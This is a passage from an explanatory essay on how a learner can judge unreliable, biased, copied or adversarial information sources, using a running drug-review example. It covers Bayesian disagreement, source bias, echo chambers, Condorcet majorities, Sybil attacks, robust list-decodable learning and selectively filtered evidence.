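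Making the doubt smaller doesn't solve the problem. The readers can still disagree however confident each one is and however close their expected shares are, as long as the ranges don't overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model has a model of this kind close to it, in which each reader is almost certain that they will learn the truth, yet the readers are almost certain to disagree. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem still holds, but only for predictions, so Ruth and Simon will agree that 76% of tomorrow's posts will be favourable but disagree about whether the drug works.

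The sharp edges of the ranges are artificial, because Simon treats a share of 74.4% as near proof and one of 74.6% as worthless. If his density falls gradually instead, the result depends on its tails, meaning how quickly it falls at shares far from the one he expects. Suppose Ruth expects 80% of posts to be favourable if the drug works and 20% if it fails, while Simon expects 60% and 40%. If the share settles at 80%, it is 20 points from what Simon expected of a working drug and 40 points from what he expected of a failed one.

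If Simon's density has a polynomial tail, for example one that falls with the square of the distance, then 80% is (40/20)² = 4 times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, Simon ends up giving the drug an 80% chance of working, while Ruth gives it close to 100%. Making him more confident in his figures does not change this, because it lowers both densities in the same proportion. If his density falls exponentially or faster, as a normal distribution does, more confidence brings him into agreement with Ruth. With a normal distribution, the factor of 4 becomes about 400 for a standard deviation of 10 points and about 26 billion for 5 points.

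Polynomial tails arise in an ordinary situation, when a person thinks that her errors follow a normal distribution but isn't sure how large they are. So readers tend to end up agreeing if they are confident about how far off they might be, but may not if they are unsure. With smooth densities, however, a sizeable lasting disagreement also requires the two to interpret the posts substantially differently. If they expected 76% and 74%, Simon's ratio with the same polynomial tail would be 625, and he would end up above 99%.

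Disagreement may also take a long time to appear. In the example with sharp edges, suppose that 76% of the first 300 posts are favourable. Three hundred posts are too few to tell 76% from 74%, so both readers are more than 99% sure that the drug works. Simon needs tens of thousands of posts to see that the share is outside his range, and he then goes back to being 67% sure. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the doubt is small enough, the readers' beliefs will stay close for any given length of time before they separate. Someone who reads a few hundred posts in her life may never see enough of them for this to happen.

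### Judging a source by whether it sounds right

A learner who can't check a source's claims can still judge how plausible they are. Ruth did this when an unfamiliar outlet reported a lifelong cure for migraine, and her trust in it fell from 50% to 17%. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, she compares how likely she thinks the claim is to be true with how likely an unreliable source would be to make it. Her trust rises if the first probability is higher and falls if it is lower. For example, if an unreliable source would make the claim half the time, hearing it raises her trust only if she already thought it more likely true than false.

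Olsson's model works similarly, but allows any accuracy from 0 to 1. Suppose Ruth gives each possible accuracy a weight proportional to the accuracy itself, so she expects a source to be right two thirds of the time. If the source makes a claim she thought 90% probable, the accuracy she expects rises from 67% to 74%. If she thought the claim only 10% probable, the accuracy she expects falls to 55%, although her probability for the claim still rises to 18%.

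The models give different results for a source that contradicts itself. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source never makes a mistake, so one that answers yes and later no to the same question must be a randomiser, and Ruth should ignore both answers. In Olsson's model, if Ruth had no opinion on the question, the contradiction only lowers the source's expected accuracy from 67% to 60%.

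*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports that people do judge sources in this way. Participants read, for instance, that a man called Michael recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Some were told that Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. Participants rated his reliability from 0 to 10, before and after they learned what he had said.

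Among 131 people, recruited largely through a Swedish university, an expected claim raised the rating by about 0.5 points and an unexpected one lowered it by about 1.1. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people online, they found the same rise, but the fall was only 0.2 points and might have been chance. In a further experiment with 416 people, nobody mentioned reliability. Participants read one claim by a source and then rated a second, neutral claim by the same source. They rated the neutral claim about 0.6 points more convincing if the earlier one had been expected.

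Collins and colleagues also found that a claim became less convincing when an unreliable source made it, by 0.7 points in one sample and 1.7 in the other. This fits Olsson's model, but not Bovens and Hartmann's basic one, in which an unreliable source's claim provides no evidence either way. However, participants rated how convincing the claim was, so some may have reacted to how it sounded coming from a drug addict without thinking it was less likely to be true.

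There is a good case for judging a source by how often it agrees with the learner's own guesses. Suppose Ruth guesses correctly whether a drug works 70% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the source's. She will agree with a source that is 90% accurate on 66% of drugs, with a coin-tosser on 50%, and with a liar who is right 10% of the time on 34%. She can therefore calculate a source's accuracy from how often they agree, without ever learning whether any drug works. Her guesses only need to be better than chance, as long as she knows by how much.

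But if Ruth is wrong about how accurate her own guesses are, she will misjudge the sources too. If her guesses are right only 30% of the time, she will agree with the accurate source on 34% of drugs and take it for a liar, while she will agree with the liar on 66% and trust it. This is the same problem as with the two camps, with Ruth as one of them.

Her trust can also mislead her when she has no opinion to begin with. Suppose a liar tells her ten times that a useless drug works, each time claiming to have investigated it afresh. If she starts at 50% and with the mild trust described above, the exact Bayesian calculation makes her 92% sure of the claim and leads her to expect the liar to be accurate 86% of the time. An honest source that repeated a true claim ten times would have the same effect. Computer simulations based on Olsson's model usually have the learner revise her belief and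 her trust separately after each report, a shortcut that makes her even more credulous. After three such reports, she is 90% sure of the claim, compared with 80% under the exact calculation.

### A slightly biased yardstick

Few people are wrong about drugs 70% of the time, but *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows that a far smaller fault can do similar damage. In the paper's model, the learner faces a new question in each period and never finds out any of the answers. She judges her sources by comparing their reports with her own reasoning about each question.

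The state is now a number, such as how much better or worse than average a new drug is, and it follows a standard normal distribution. A source's accuracy, α, is the correlation between its reports and the state. Its bias, β, is the correlation between its reports and a factor irrelevant to the truth. In the paper, that factor is the conservative position on each issue, so a source may lean right or left. In Ruth's case, the factor is novelty, and we assume that new kinds of drug are on average no better or worse than old kinds.

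Ruth's own reasoning has an accuracy, a, and a bias, b, defined in the same way. She knows a, but she is certain that b is zero. Gentzkow and colleagues support this assumption with psychological research which finds that people are unaware of their biases or underestimate them. If all the quantities have a variance of one, then

source's report = α × state + β × novelty + noise

Ruth's reasoning = a × state + b × novelty + noise

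The noise terms are independent of each other and of everything else. Over many drugs, Ruth therefore observes a correlation of aα + bβ between the reports and her own reasoning. She thinks that b is zero, so she attributes all of it to the source's accuracy and divides by a:

inferred accuracy = (aα + bβ)/a = α + bβ/a

The last term is her mistake. She divides the bias b by a, so even a small bias can cause a large mistake if her reasoning is weak. Suppose her accuracy a is 0.1 and b is 0.08. At that accuracy, she correctly guesses whether a drug is better or worse than average about 53% of the time.

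| Source | Accuracy | Bias towards novelty | Correlation with Ruth's reasoning | Accuracy that Ruth infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Worthless, praises whatever is new | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Mediocre, leans towards the new | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Worthless, condemns whatever is new | 0 | −1 | −0.08 | −0.8 |

The good source would correctly say whether a drug is better than average about 80% of the time, and the worthless one 50% of the time, but Ruth can't tell them apart. She prefers the mediocre source to both. She thinks the last source is a liar, although it is only biased in the opposite direction from her.

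Part of the problem is that Ruth knows her reasoning is weak. She expects even a perfect source to correlate only 0.1 with her reasoning, so a correlation of 0.08 looks impressive. If her reasoning had an accuracy of 0.5 and the same small bias, she would estimate the worthless source's accuracy at only 0.16.

In this model, the learner's best estimate of a drug's quality is the source's inferred accuracy times its report. If she ignored all the sources and called every drug average, her mean squared error would be 1. Using the good source lowers the error to 0.36, but using the worthless one raises it to 1.64.

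These results describe what happens after Ruth has seen a very large number of drugs. To estimate a source's accuracy to within about 0.1, she would have to compare its reports with her own reasoning on roughly 10,000 drugs. For the first 150 or so, luck would typically affect her trust in the worthless source more than her bias would, and after that her bias would matter more. Someone who follows the news on many subjects makes such comparisons every day, but would still need years to make 10,000.

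If Ruth also kept track of novelty, she would find that it has a correlation of 0.08 with her reasoning and conclude, in the same way, that it has a correlation of 0.8 with how well drugs work. She would then have a theory to justify her trust in the worthless source. But this would contradict her opinion of the good source, because two unrelated quantities can't both have a correlation of 0.8 with the same thing. Gentzkow and colleagues let the learner resolve such contradictions by revising her opinion of herself, which can make a biased learner overconfident as well. By their formulas, Ruth would decide that her own accuracy is at least 0.113, when it is really 0.1, and would slightly lower her opinion of both novelty and the good source.

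Ruth's certainty that she is unbiased misleads her, but without it she could not learn from agreement at all. Gentzkow and colleagues show that a learner with nothing she trusts in this way would never learn which sources to believe, because she could not rule out that a given source is perfect, worthless or always wrong. If Ruth allowed that her bias could be anything between −0.08 and 0.08, a correlation of 0.08 would be compatible with any accuracy from zero to almost one. The amplification also remains if she concedes a small bias of some fixed size.

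### What brings learning back

If Ruth found out how ten drugs had turned out, she could tell the good source from the worthless one, because usually only the good source's reports would correlate highly with the outcomes. She couldn't tell them apart by comparing their reports with her own reasoning, no matter how many drugs she compared. In the case of the two camps, if she could check 2% of drugs, she would typically reach odds of 99 to 1 after about 130 drugs.

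In *Why do echo chambers form?*, Perfors and Navarro (2019) simulated groups of 6 or 18 honest Bayesian learners who taught each other about a question whose answer was a point on a plane. Each learner listened more to those she trusted, and she trusted others more if they said the sort of thing she would have said. When the learners' starting beliefs were far apart relative to the variation each expected in the evidence, the groups tended to split into clusters that settled on different answers, with high trust within each cluster and low trust between them. A small amount of truth can reunite a group that has split this way.

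Perfors and Navarro tried two remedies. When the learners mostly avoided the subject they disagreed about, they came to trust each other, but their beliefs on that subject drifted further apart. When some of the learners' data instead came from the true answer, the echo chambers disappeared. Even 2% made a large difference, and at about 4% everyone trusted everyone else.

These percentages come from a simulation without liars, in which all the learners already agreed that the source of the truth was trustworthy. Outside a simulation, that agreement may be the hardest thing to get. If Simon thinks the manufacturer has bribed the regulator, he will see the regulator's findings as just another camp's reports.

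A learner without a regulator might instead check whether a new piece of evidence fits with everything else she believes. One measure of coherence, or how well a set of claims fits together, is the probability that they are all true divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. If two claims each have a probability of 0.3 and are both true with probability 0.27, their coherence is 0.27/(0.3 × 0.3) = 3. A value of 1 means the claims have no bearing on each other, and a value below 1 means they conflict.

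In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulated learners who had to estimate the probabilities in a small network of linked events, such as clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Some learners accepted all the evidence they received, while others rejected any that would have made their beliefs less coherent. Rejecting this evidence made their beliefs more accurate when much of the evidence was noise, but less accurate when there was little noise or when the evidence erred systematically in one direction.

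This kind of filter has both helped and misled physicists. In 2011, the OPERA experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most physicists doubted the result because it contradicted relativity, and the cause turned out to be a badly connected fibre-optic cable. In 1913, Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron that was slightly off because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often got better values, but Trpin and Justin describe how scientists played these down because they did not fit with Millikan's, and the correction took decades. The filter is useful against random error but much less useful against a manipulator, who can make his false reports as coherent as he likes. If Ruth already believes some of them, the filter may even make her reject the truth.

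Reports alone can reveal more if the sources are honest. Joseph Singleton and Richard Booth study this case in *Truth-Tracking with Non-Expert Information Sources*. They assume that a source who is expert on a question reports only the truth about it, while one who isn't eventually reports every answer that seems possible to her. For example, a neurologist might always say that a drug prevents migraines but keep changing her answer about whether it harms the liver, while a liver specialist is consistent about the liver but not about migraines. Ruth can tell from this who is expert on what, and can work out the truth about the drug even though neither doctor knows all of it. She has to assume that nobody is lying, because a manipulator who gave the same false answer every time would look like an expert.

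## Does consulting many different sources protect the learner?

Even if Ruth can't judge any single outlet, she might hope that if she consults many, the rest will outvote the few that mislead her. Suppose that eleven outlets each judge a drug correctly 70% of the time, and that one outlet's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If Ruth follows the majority, she will be right about 92% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of such outlets grows, if each is right more than half the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 8% of the time, and adding more outlets lowers that further.

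Now suppose ten of the outlets rewrite what the eleventh published. All eleven are then right or wrong together, so the majority is right 70% of the time. Ruth gains nothing by reading the other ten, and if she doesn't know about the copying, she will be badly overconfident. When all eleven praise a drug she thought had an even chance of working, she will put the odds that it works at (0.7/0.3)^11, or about 11,000 to 1, although the correct odds are 7 to 3.

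Occasional copying also lowers accuracy. If all the outlets rewrite the same press release for 30% of drugs and investigate the rest separately, a majority of eleven is right 86% of the time. Adding more outlets of this kind can't raise Ruth's accuracy above 91%, so eleven independent outlets are better than a thousand that sometimes share a press release.

Ruth can look for signs of copying. Eleven independent outlets with 70% accuracy would all agree about only 2% of drugs, so constant agreement should make her suspicious. But she needs some idea of how accurate the outlets are, because eleven independent outlets with 99% accuracy would all agree about 90% of drugs. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two independent outlets with 70% accuracy are both wrong about 9% of drugs, while an outlet and its copier are both wrong about 30%, which gives a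 likelihood ratio of 3.3 in favour of copying. When both are right, the ratio is only 1.4.

### Different opinions and independent errors

Condorcet's result requires sources to make their errors independently, given the true state of the world. People who recommend consulting a range of sources often mean sources with different opinions, which doesn't guarantee independent errors. A left-wing and a right-wing newspaper may disagree about most things but make the same error about a drug because both rely on the manufacturer's press release. Eleven laboratories may all hope the drug works, but if each runs its own trial, their chance errors will usually be independent.

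Independent sources can be valuable even if they all lean the same way. Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz (2020), in *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent*, compared sources with the same overall error rate but different biases. They found that a learner who knows the biases does best with sources that all lean as far as possible towards the less likely answer.

Suppose a third of new migraine drugs work, and an ordinary outlet is wrong about 20% of drugs. An enthusiastic outlet that praised every drug that works and 30% of those that fail would also be wrong about 20%. If Ruth followed the majority of five ordinary outlets, she would be wrong about 5.8% of drugs. With five enthusiastic outlets, a single critical article would show that a drug fails, because these outlets praise every drug that works. She should therefore believe that a drug works only if all five praise it, and she would then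 be wrong about only 0.16% of drugs.

The manufacturer's outlet is a worse enthusiast of this sort because it praises half of the drugs that fail. Five outlets with the same rule would mislead Ruth about only 2.1% of drugs if they erred independently, which is better than five ordinary outlets. But if the manufacturer owned all five, it would have them praise the same failed drugs, and she would be wrong about a third of all drugs. Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz assume independence because a reader who can't see how her sources are connected has little basis for assuming anything else, but that assumption benefits a manipulator.

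### How many liars can a majority absorb?

Suppose the manufacturer buys some of the eleven outlets and has them give the wrong answer every time, while the rest remain independent and 70% accurate. The majority answer is right 73% of the time if the manufacturer buys two outlets, 55% if it buys three, and 33% if it buys four. With three bought, Ruth would do better to follow a single honest outlet, but she doesn't know which ones are honest.

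With a very large number of sources, the majority is right if correct votes from honest sources make up more than half of all votes. If honest sources never make mistakes, they only need to be a majority. If they are right 70% of the time, they need to make up more than 71% of all sources, because 0.7 × 0.71 is about a half.

Computer scientists often cite a different limit, which requires that fewer than a third of the participants be dishonest. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives this limit for agreement among receivers. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of them, or the commander himself, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

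Three generals can't manage this if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

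With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants all have the same three messages, so they reach the same decision. In general, coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order.

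The one-third limit doesn't apply to Ruth's problem. The generals succeed if they all follow the same order, even a foolish one, but Ruth wants to know whether the drug works. The traitors also rely on telling different people different things, while an outlet prints the same article for everyone. The limit would matter if Ruth and Simon had to act together and the manufacturer could show them different advertisements.

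### One manipulator with many names

These limits are all fractions of the number of sources, so a manipulator can get past them by inventing more sources. In *The Sybil Attack*, John Douceur (2002) considers computer networks that guard against faulty or hostile members by giving several of them the same job. This protection fails if one member can pose as many. Douceur shows that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such an attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

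One of these assumptions is that everyone has about the same resources. A forum could make each new member solve a puzzle that occupies a computer for an hour, but a company with a thousand computers could open a thousand accounts. The forum would also have to set everyone's puzzles at the same time, or one computer could solve several of them, one after another. An authority that checks passports or charges for each account makes the attack harder, but all the users must trust it, and a manipulator who corrupts it can open as many accounts as he likes.

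A deceiver can use fake identities to imitate both variety of opinion and independence. The manufacturer might invent a nurse, a retired engineer and a campaigner against drug companies, have them disagree about politics, and have each claim to have found independently that the drug works. Real people who collude can do the same, and verifying their identities would not expose the collusion.

Ruth could try to group sources that tend to report alike, so that two hundred accounts run by one company count as one source. Etuk, Norman and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for Truth Discovery under Resource Constraints*, tested such a method in a simulation with 100 sources. Their program learned which visible features, such as a source's followers on a social network, were associated with similar reports, and then how many sources to consult in each group. Its estimates were about as accurate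 as those of a program that consulted every source and discounted the untrustworthy ones, but it needed fewer reports. However, the simulated learner eventually found out the truth about each question, and the colluding sources did not disguise their features, whereas a careful manipulator would.

### When most reports are false

If manipulators can outnumber honest sources, the learner needs a method that works with an honest minority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies the case where only a fraction α of the data is honest and an adversary may have chosen the rest. It shows that the learner can often still produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called *list-decodable learning*.

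Suppose 1,000 people on a forum report how many migraine days a month the drug has saved them. Ruth knows that at least 250 reports are honest, and that honest reports mostly fall within a day or two of the true average. She finds four groups of 250 reports, centred on 0, 4, 8 and 12 days.

Any one of these groups could be the honest one. If the truth is 4 days, the manufacturer and its rivals could have invented the other three groups, but they could equally have invented the group at 4 if the truth is 8. Ruth can't tell from the posts alone which group is honest, so she has to keep all four answers. But she doesn't need many more, because 1,000 reports can't contain more than four separate groups of 250.

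A manipulator who tries to keep false reports from forming a separate cluster can't do much harm. If the 750 false reports were all about one day above the true average, they would blend in with the honest ones but raise the overall average by only about three quarters of a day. To mislead Ruth by more, the manipulator would have to move them further from the true average, where she could recognise them as a separate cluster.

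Accuracy still depends on the honest share, α. Charikar and colleagues prove an error bound roughly proportional to 1/√α, so the bound doubles when the honest share falls to a quarter of what it was. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that in many such problems no method can keep the error below a fixed limit as the honest share approaches zero. If the manufacturer can open accounts freely, it can therefore make Ruth's list longer and less accurate.

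A few reports that she knows to be genuine would let her choose from the list. If her neurologist introduces her to one real patient who saved 8 days, the other three groups become very unlikely. The number of verified reports needed to choose among m candidates is proportional to log m, so a list of 1,000 requires only about three times as many as a list of ten. Charikar and colleagues call this the *semi-verified* model.

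Verified reports can also make the final answer more accurate, but greater accuracy requires a longer list of candidate answers and many more reports. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) prove in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that, when honest data follow a normal distribution, the list must have about exp(C × log²(1/α)/ε²) entries to include an answer within a distance ε of the truth, where C is a constant. To pick from this list, their method needs a number of verified reports proportional to log²(1/α)/ε⁴, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many.

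To learn a single quantity, such as migraine days saved, Ruth could do as well by averaging the verified reports and ignoring the forum. The forum becomes useful when she wants to learn many quantities at once, such as the drug's effect on each of 500 symptoms. Chen and colleagues require the same number of verified reports however many quantities she wants to learn.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply the same idea to people who rate things. Suppose Ruth wants to find the best of several thousand clinics from patients' ratings, and only a tenth of the raters are reliable. Reliable raters roughly agree about which clinics are better, so they form one large group, and there can be at most ten separate groups of that size. Ruth visits some clinics herself and follows the group whose ratings match her own. The number of visits she needs doesn't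 grow with the number of clinics or raters. Halving the reliable share barely increases the number of visits, but by the paper's formula each rater must then rate eight times as many clinics.

She can't skip these visits, because dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern exactly but shuffle which clinic gets which rating. Their group would then look just as consistent as the reliable one. She should also make her visits after the ratings are in, so that no rater can adjust their ratings to what she finds.

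### Knowing where each report came from

On the forum, Ruth sorted individual posts without considering who wrote them. She can do much better if she has many reports from each source and knows which source each report came from, provided that most sources are honest.

Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed in 1993 that if an adversary controls a fixed fraction of a single data set, no learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions, however much data she collects. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) that this limit no longer holds if the data come in labelled batches from separate sources. Suppose Ruth wants to predict whom the drug will help, and several clinics each send her records of patients who took it. Even if an adversary replaces all the records from fewer than half of the clinics,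 her predictions approach the best possible as the number of records per clinic grows.

This works because honest clinics' records resemble one another more closely as they accumulate. A corrupted clinic's records do little harm if they resemble the honest ones, and Ruth can discard them if they differ from the majority's. If she pools all the records first, she can no longer compare the clinics, and Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no method of cleaning the pooled data can make up for this.

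With m records from each clinic, k honest clinics and a corrupted share of α, the error beyond the unavoidable minimum is at most about

2s(km) + 6αs(m)

Here s(n) bounds how far n honest records can mislead a learner by chance, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Adding clinics reduces the first term but not the second. Ten clinics with 10,000 records each provide the same total as 1,000 clinics with 100 records each, but the second term is about ten times larger for the 1,000 clinics. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that if each source provides only a fixed number of records, an adversary can always keep a learner away from the optimum, whatever method the learner uses. A long record from each source therefore helps a learner catch manipulators more than a large number of sources does.

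Many people now read average ratings or machine-written summaries that leave out who said what. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much these readers lose. In its model, each report comes from a source picked at random from a known population. A *source-aware* learner sees the report and knows its source's reporting rule, while a *source-blind* learner sees only the report.

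Suppose that a third of outlets are always right, a third praise everything and a third condemn everything. For a source-blind reader, each report is right two thirds of the time, and the majority verdict of eleven reports is right 88% of the time. A source-aware reader ignores the outlets that never change their verdict and needs only one report from a reliable outlet. After eleven reports, she is right 99.4% of the time.

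Immorlica and colleagues show that source-aware readers never do worse, and usually do better, when sources become more varied around the same average. Source-blind readers gain nothing, because only the average matters to them. If every outlet in the example were right two thirds of the time, the source-blind reader would do as well as before, but the source-aware reader would lose her advantage.

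The source-blind reader can catch up by reading more. Immorlica and colleagues measure how informative the average source is by ε, which is the probability that it praises a drug that works minus the probability that it praises one that fails. They prove that, in large samples, a source-blind learner needs at most

2 log(1 − ε) / log(1 − ε²)

times as many reports, which is about 2/ε when ε is small. If the average source is right 75% of the time in both states, ε is 0.5 and the limit is 4.8 times as many. If it is right 51% of the time, the limit is about 101 times. (The paper's discussion gives 8 and 200 for these cases, but its formula yields the smaller figures.)

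The worst case is a few excellent sources among many useless ones. Suppose 2% of outlets are always right, and the rest are split equally between those that praise everything and those that condemn everything. A source-aware reader needs 194 reports to be right 99% of the time. A source-blind reader needs about 13,500, because only 51% of the verdicts point to the right answer.

The theorem covers only questions with two possible answers, and it assumes that there is no "fake data", meaning that no source's praise is evidence against a drug. This assumption allows for slanted or useless sources but excludes consistent liars. Without it, the advantage of knowing the source would have no limit. If half of all outlets always told the truth and the other half always lied, a source-aware reader would learn the answer from one report, by reversing it if it came from a liar. A source-blind reader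 would learn nothing from any number of reports, because they would look like coin tosses.

Source-aware learners in this model also know more than Ruth, who can see an outlet's name but not its reporting rule.

### Going back to a distrusted source

Ruth has to keep reading an outlet to work out its rule. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described how learning from experience can go wrong when people avoid whatever has disappointed them. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one either.

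Suppose Ruth permanently stops reading an outlet as soon as its mistakes outnumber its correct reports. She will eventually drop an outlet that is right 70% of the time with probability 0.3/0.7, or 43%, usually because of bad luck early on. If an outlet has good luck early on instead, she keeps reading it and eventually learns how accurate it is. She therefore corrects her mistakes when she trusts an outlet too much, but not when she trusts it too little. A manipulator could exploit this by discrediting a good outlet once.

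The learner could wait longer, dropping an outlet only when its mistakes outnumber its correct reports by three. The chance of wrongly dropping the good outlet would then fall to 8%, but an outlet that is right only 30% of the time would last an average of 7.5 reports instead of 2.5.

Mathematicians study this trade-off as the *bandit problem*, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose Ruth has time to read only one outlet about each drug, and always finds out later whether the drug worked. Her usual outlet is right 70% of the time. She thinks another outlet has a 20% chance of being right 90% of the time and an 80% chance of being right 50% of the time. Its expected accuracy is 58%, so if she cares only about the next drug, she will never read it. But if she expects to read about 1,000 drugs, she could try it for 20 and switch if it is right about at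 least 16. On average, she would make about 34 fewer mistakes than if she stayed with her usual outlet.

Hedge avoids the problem because its learner sees every source's result. A related algorithm, Exp3, works when she sees only the result of the source she consulted. She chooses sources at random, and every source always has some chance of being chosen. When she consults a source that she rarely chooses, she gives its result extra weight to make up for the rounds in which she did not consult it. If the sources do not react to whom she has consulted, a standard bound on Exp3's regret with 100 sources and 10,000 rounds is about 3,000, compared with 152 for Hedge.

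Ruth can often avoid this drawback, because she can read an outlet without believing it. If the regulator publishes its findings on every drug, she can keep checking the accuracy of outlets she no longer follows. She can't do this if the only way to judge a drug is to take it, because she will never learn whether a distrusted outlet was right about the drugs she refused.

There is also an argument for mostly reading sources that one already agrees with. *Optimal Echo Chambers* (Martinez and Tenev, 2020) considers a learner who has time for one report and can't tell careful sources from careless ones. If careless sources are often wildly wrong, a report close to what she already expects is more likely to come from a careful one.

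Suppose Ruth expects a drug to prevent two migraine days a month, with a standard deviation of one day. Half of all sources are careful and typically err by half a day, while the others typically err by five days. If she reads only reports between zero and four days, about 75% of them will come from careful sources, compared with 50% if she reads anything. Martinez and Tenev prove that some restriction of this kind improves her estimate on average if the careless sources are bad enough. Their learner has no bias or wish for comfort, so a preference for like-minded sources is not in itself a sign of irrationality. Reading more widely may also fail to reduce disagreement, as Ruth and Simon found with the forum posts.

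But the restriction can hurt those who most need correcting. If the drug really saves six days a month, nearly all careful sources will report something close to six, and Ruth will not see those reports. Almost every report she reads will come from a careless source that happened to err toward her opinion. She will still think that 75% of them come from careful sources. Martinez and Tenev prove that, under fairly general conditions, anyone whose expectation is far enough from the truth would do better on average without the restriction.

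The argument also depends on bad sources being erratic. Martinez and Tenev note that trusting reports close to one's own expectation doesn't screen out sources whose reports vary little but are unrelated to the truth. A manufacturer that knows Ruth expects two days can claim three, and her filter will let the claim through.

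## Can a source mislead by saying only true things?

Suppose the manufacturer runs ten small trials of a new drug. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.5 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Four succeed, and the fifth outlet reports those four accurately without mentioning the other six. Ruth can check every sentence and find nothing false.

If she takes the report at face value, each success multiplies her odds that the drug works by 0.5/0.3. Together, the four successes multiply her odds by (5/3)^4, or about 7.7, which raises her probability from one third to 79%. But each failed trial should multiply her odds by 0.5/0.7. If she knows that there were ten trials, she can work out that six failed, and the combined multiplier becomes (5/3)^4 × (5/7)^6, or about 1.02. Her probability should then rise only to 34%.

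### The clever arguer

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" selling a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he needn't tell the buyer everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Bayes' rule requires the buyer to take account of everything she learns, so it seems that he could make her believe whatever he liked if he had enough signs to choose from.

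She can avoid being misled by considering both the fact about the stamp and the man's choice to tell her about it. She should ask how likely he would be to say this if the box held a diamond, and how likely if it were empty.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If his rule is to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

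The answer to the Monty Hall problem also depends on the source's rule. A prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to show an empty room. If he always opens a door he knows has no prize behind it, she doubles her chances by switching to the remaining door. If he would have opened that door whatever was behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when her first choice was right, switching always loses.

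Ruth's article about four successful trials could also mean very different things:

| What the manufacturer and outlet did | Likelihood ratio of the report | Ruth's probability, starting from one third |
|---|---|---|
| Ran four trials and reported them all | 7.7 | 79% |
| Ran ten, had room for four, and put successes first | 2.4 | 54% |
| Ran ten and reported every success | 1.02 | 34% |
| Ran twenty and reported every success | 0.035 | 2% |

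In the second row, the article shows only that at least four trials succeeded, which has a probability of 83% if the drug works and 35% if it doesn't.

Replying to a reader, Yudkowsky explains how the buyer's belief should change while the arguer is speaking. Suppose Ruth starts at 50%, knows there were ten trials, and reads about the successes one at a time. Her probability rises to 51% with the first, 54% with the second, 60% with the third and 70% with the fourth, because each success rules out a lower total. When the article ends, it drops back to 51%, because she now knows there was no fifth success.

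Ignoring the outlet because its evidence is selected would also be a mistake. If it had reported seven successes out of ten, the correct likelihood ratio would have been 13. Yudkowsky warns that people who understand filtering can use it as an excuse to dismiss any argument they dislike. Someone who takes sides on an issue probably already knows the best arguments for her side, so hearing the opposing case gives her no reason to imagine further arguments in her favour.

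Courts deal with filtering by hearing two biased parties. If a rival company published the six failures, Ruth would have all ten results and wouldn't need to know either company's rule. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but that many real questions have more than two sides. The rival would also have to know about the failed trials, which a manufacturer has no reason to disclose.

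### When the learner doesn't know how much is missing

Ruth could correct for the missing trials because she knew how many there were. If she didn't know, she would have to consider each possible number and weight it by its probability. Suppose she initially thinks five and ten trials are equally likely. If the drug works, the probability of exactly four successes is 0.156 with five trials and 0.205 with ten. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.028 and 0.200. The likelihood ratio is therefore (0.156 + 0.205)/(0.028 + 0.200), or about 1.6. This is higher than the 1.02 she would use if she knew there were ten trials, but far below the 7.7 she would get by ignoring the missing trials.

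A manipulator can do more damage by running more trials than Ruth thinks possible. Suppose she is certain that there were ten trials, but the manufacturer runs twenty trials of a useless drug. Typically six succeed, and the outlet reports only those six. Ruth thinks that six out of ten succeeded and multiplies her odds that the drug works by 5.6. Given six successes in twenty trials, she should multiply them by 0.19.

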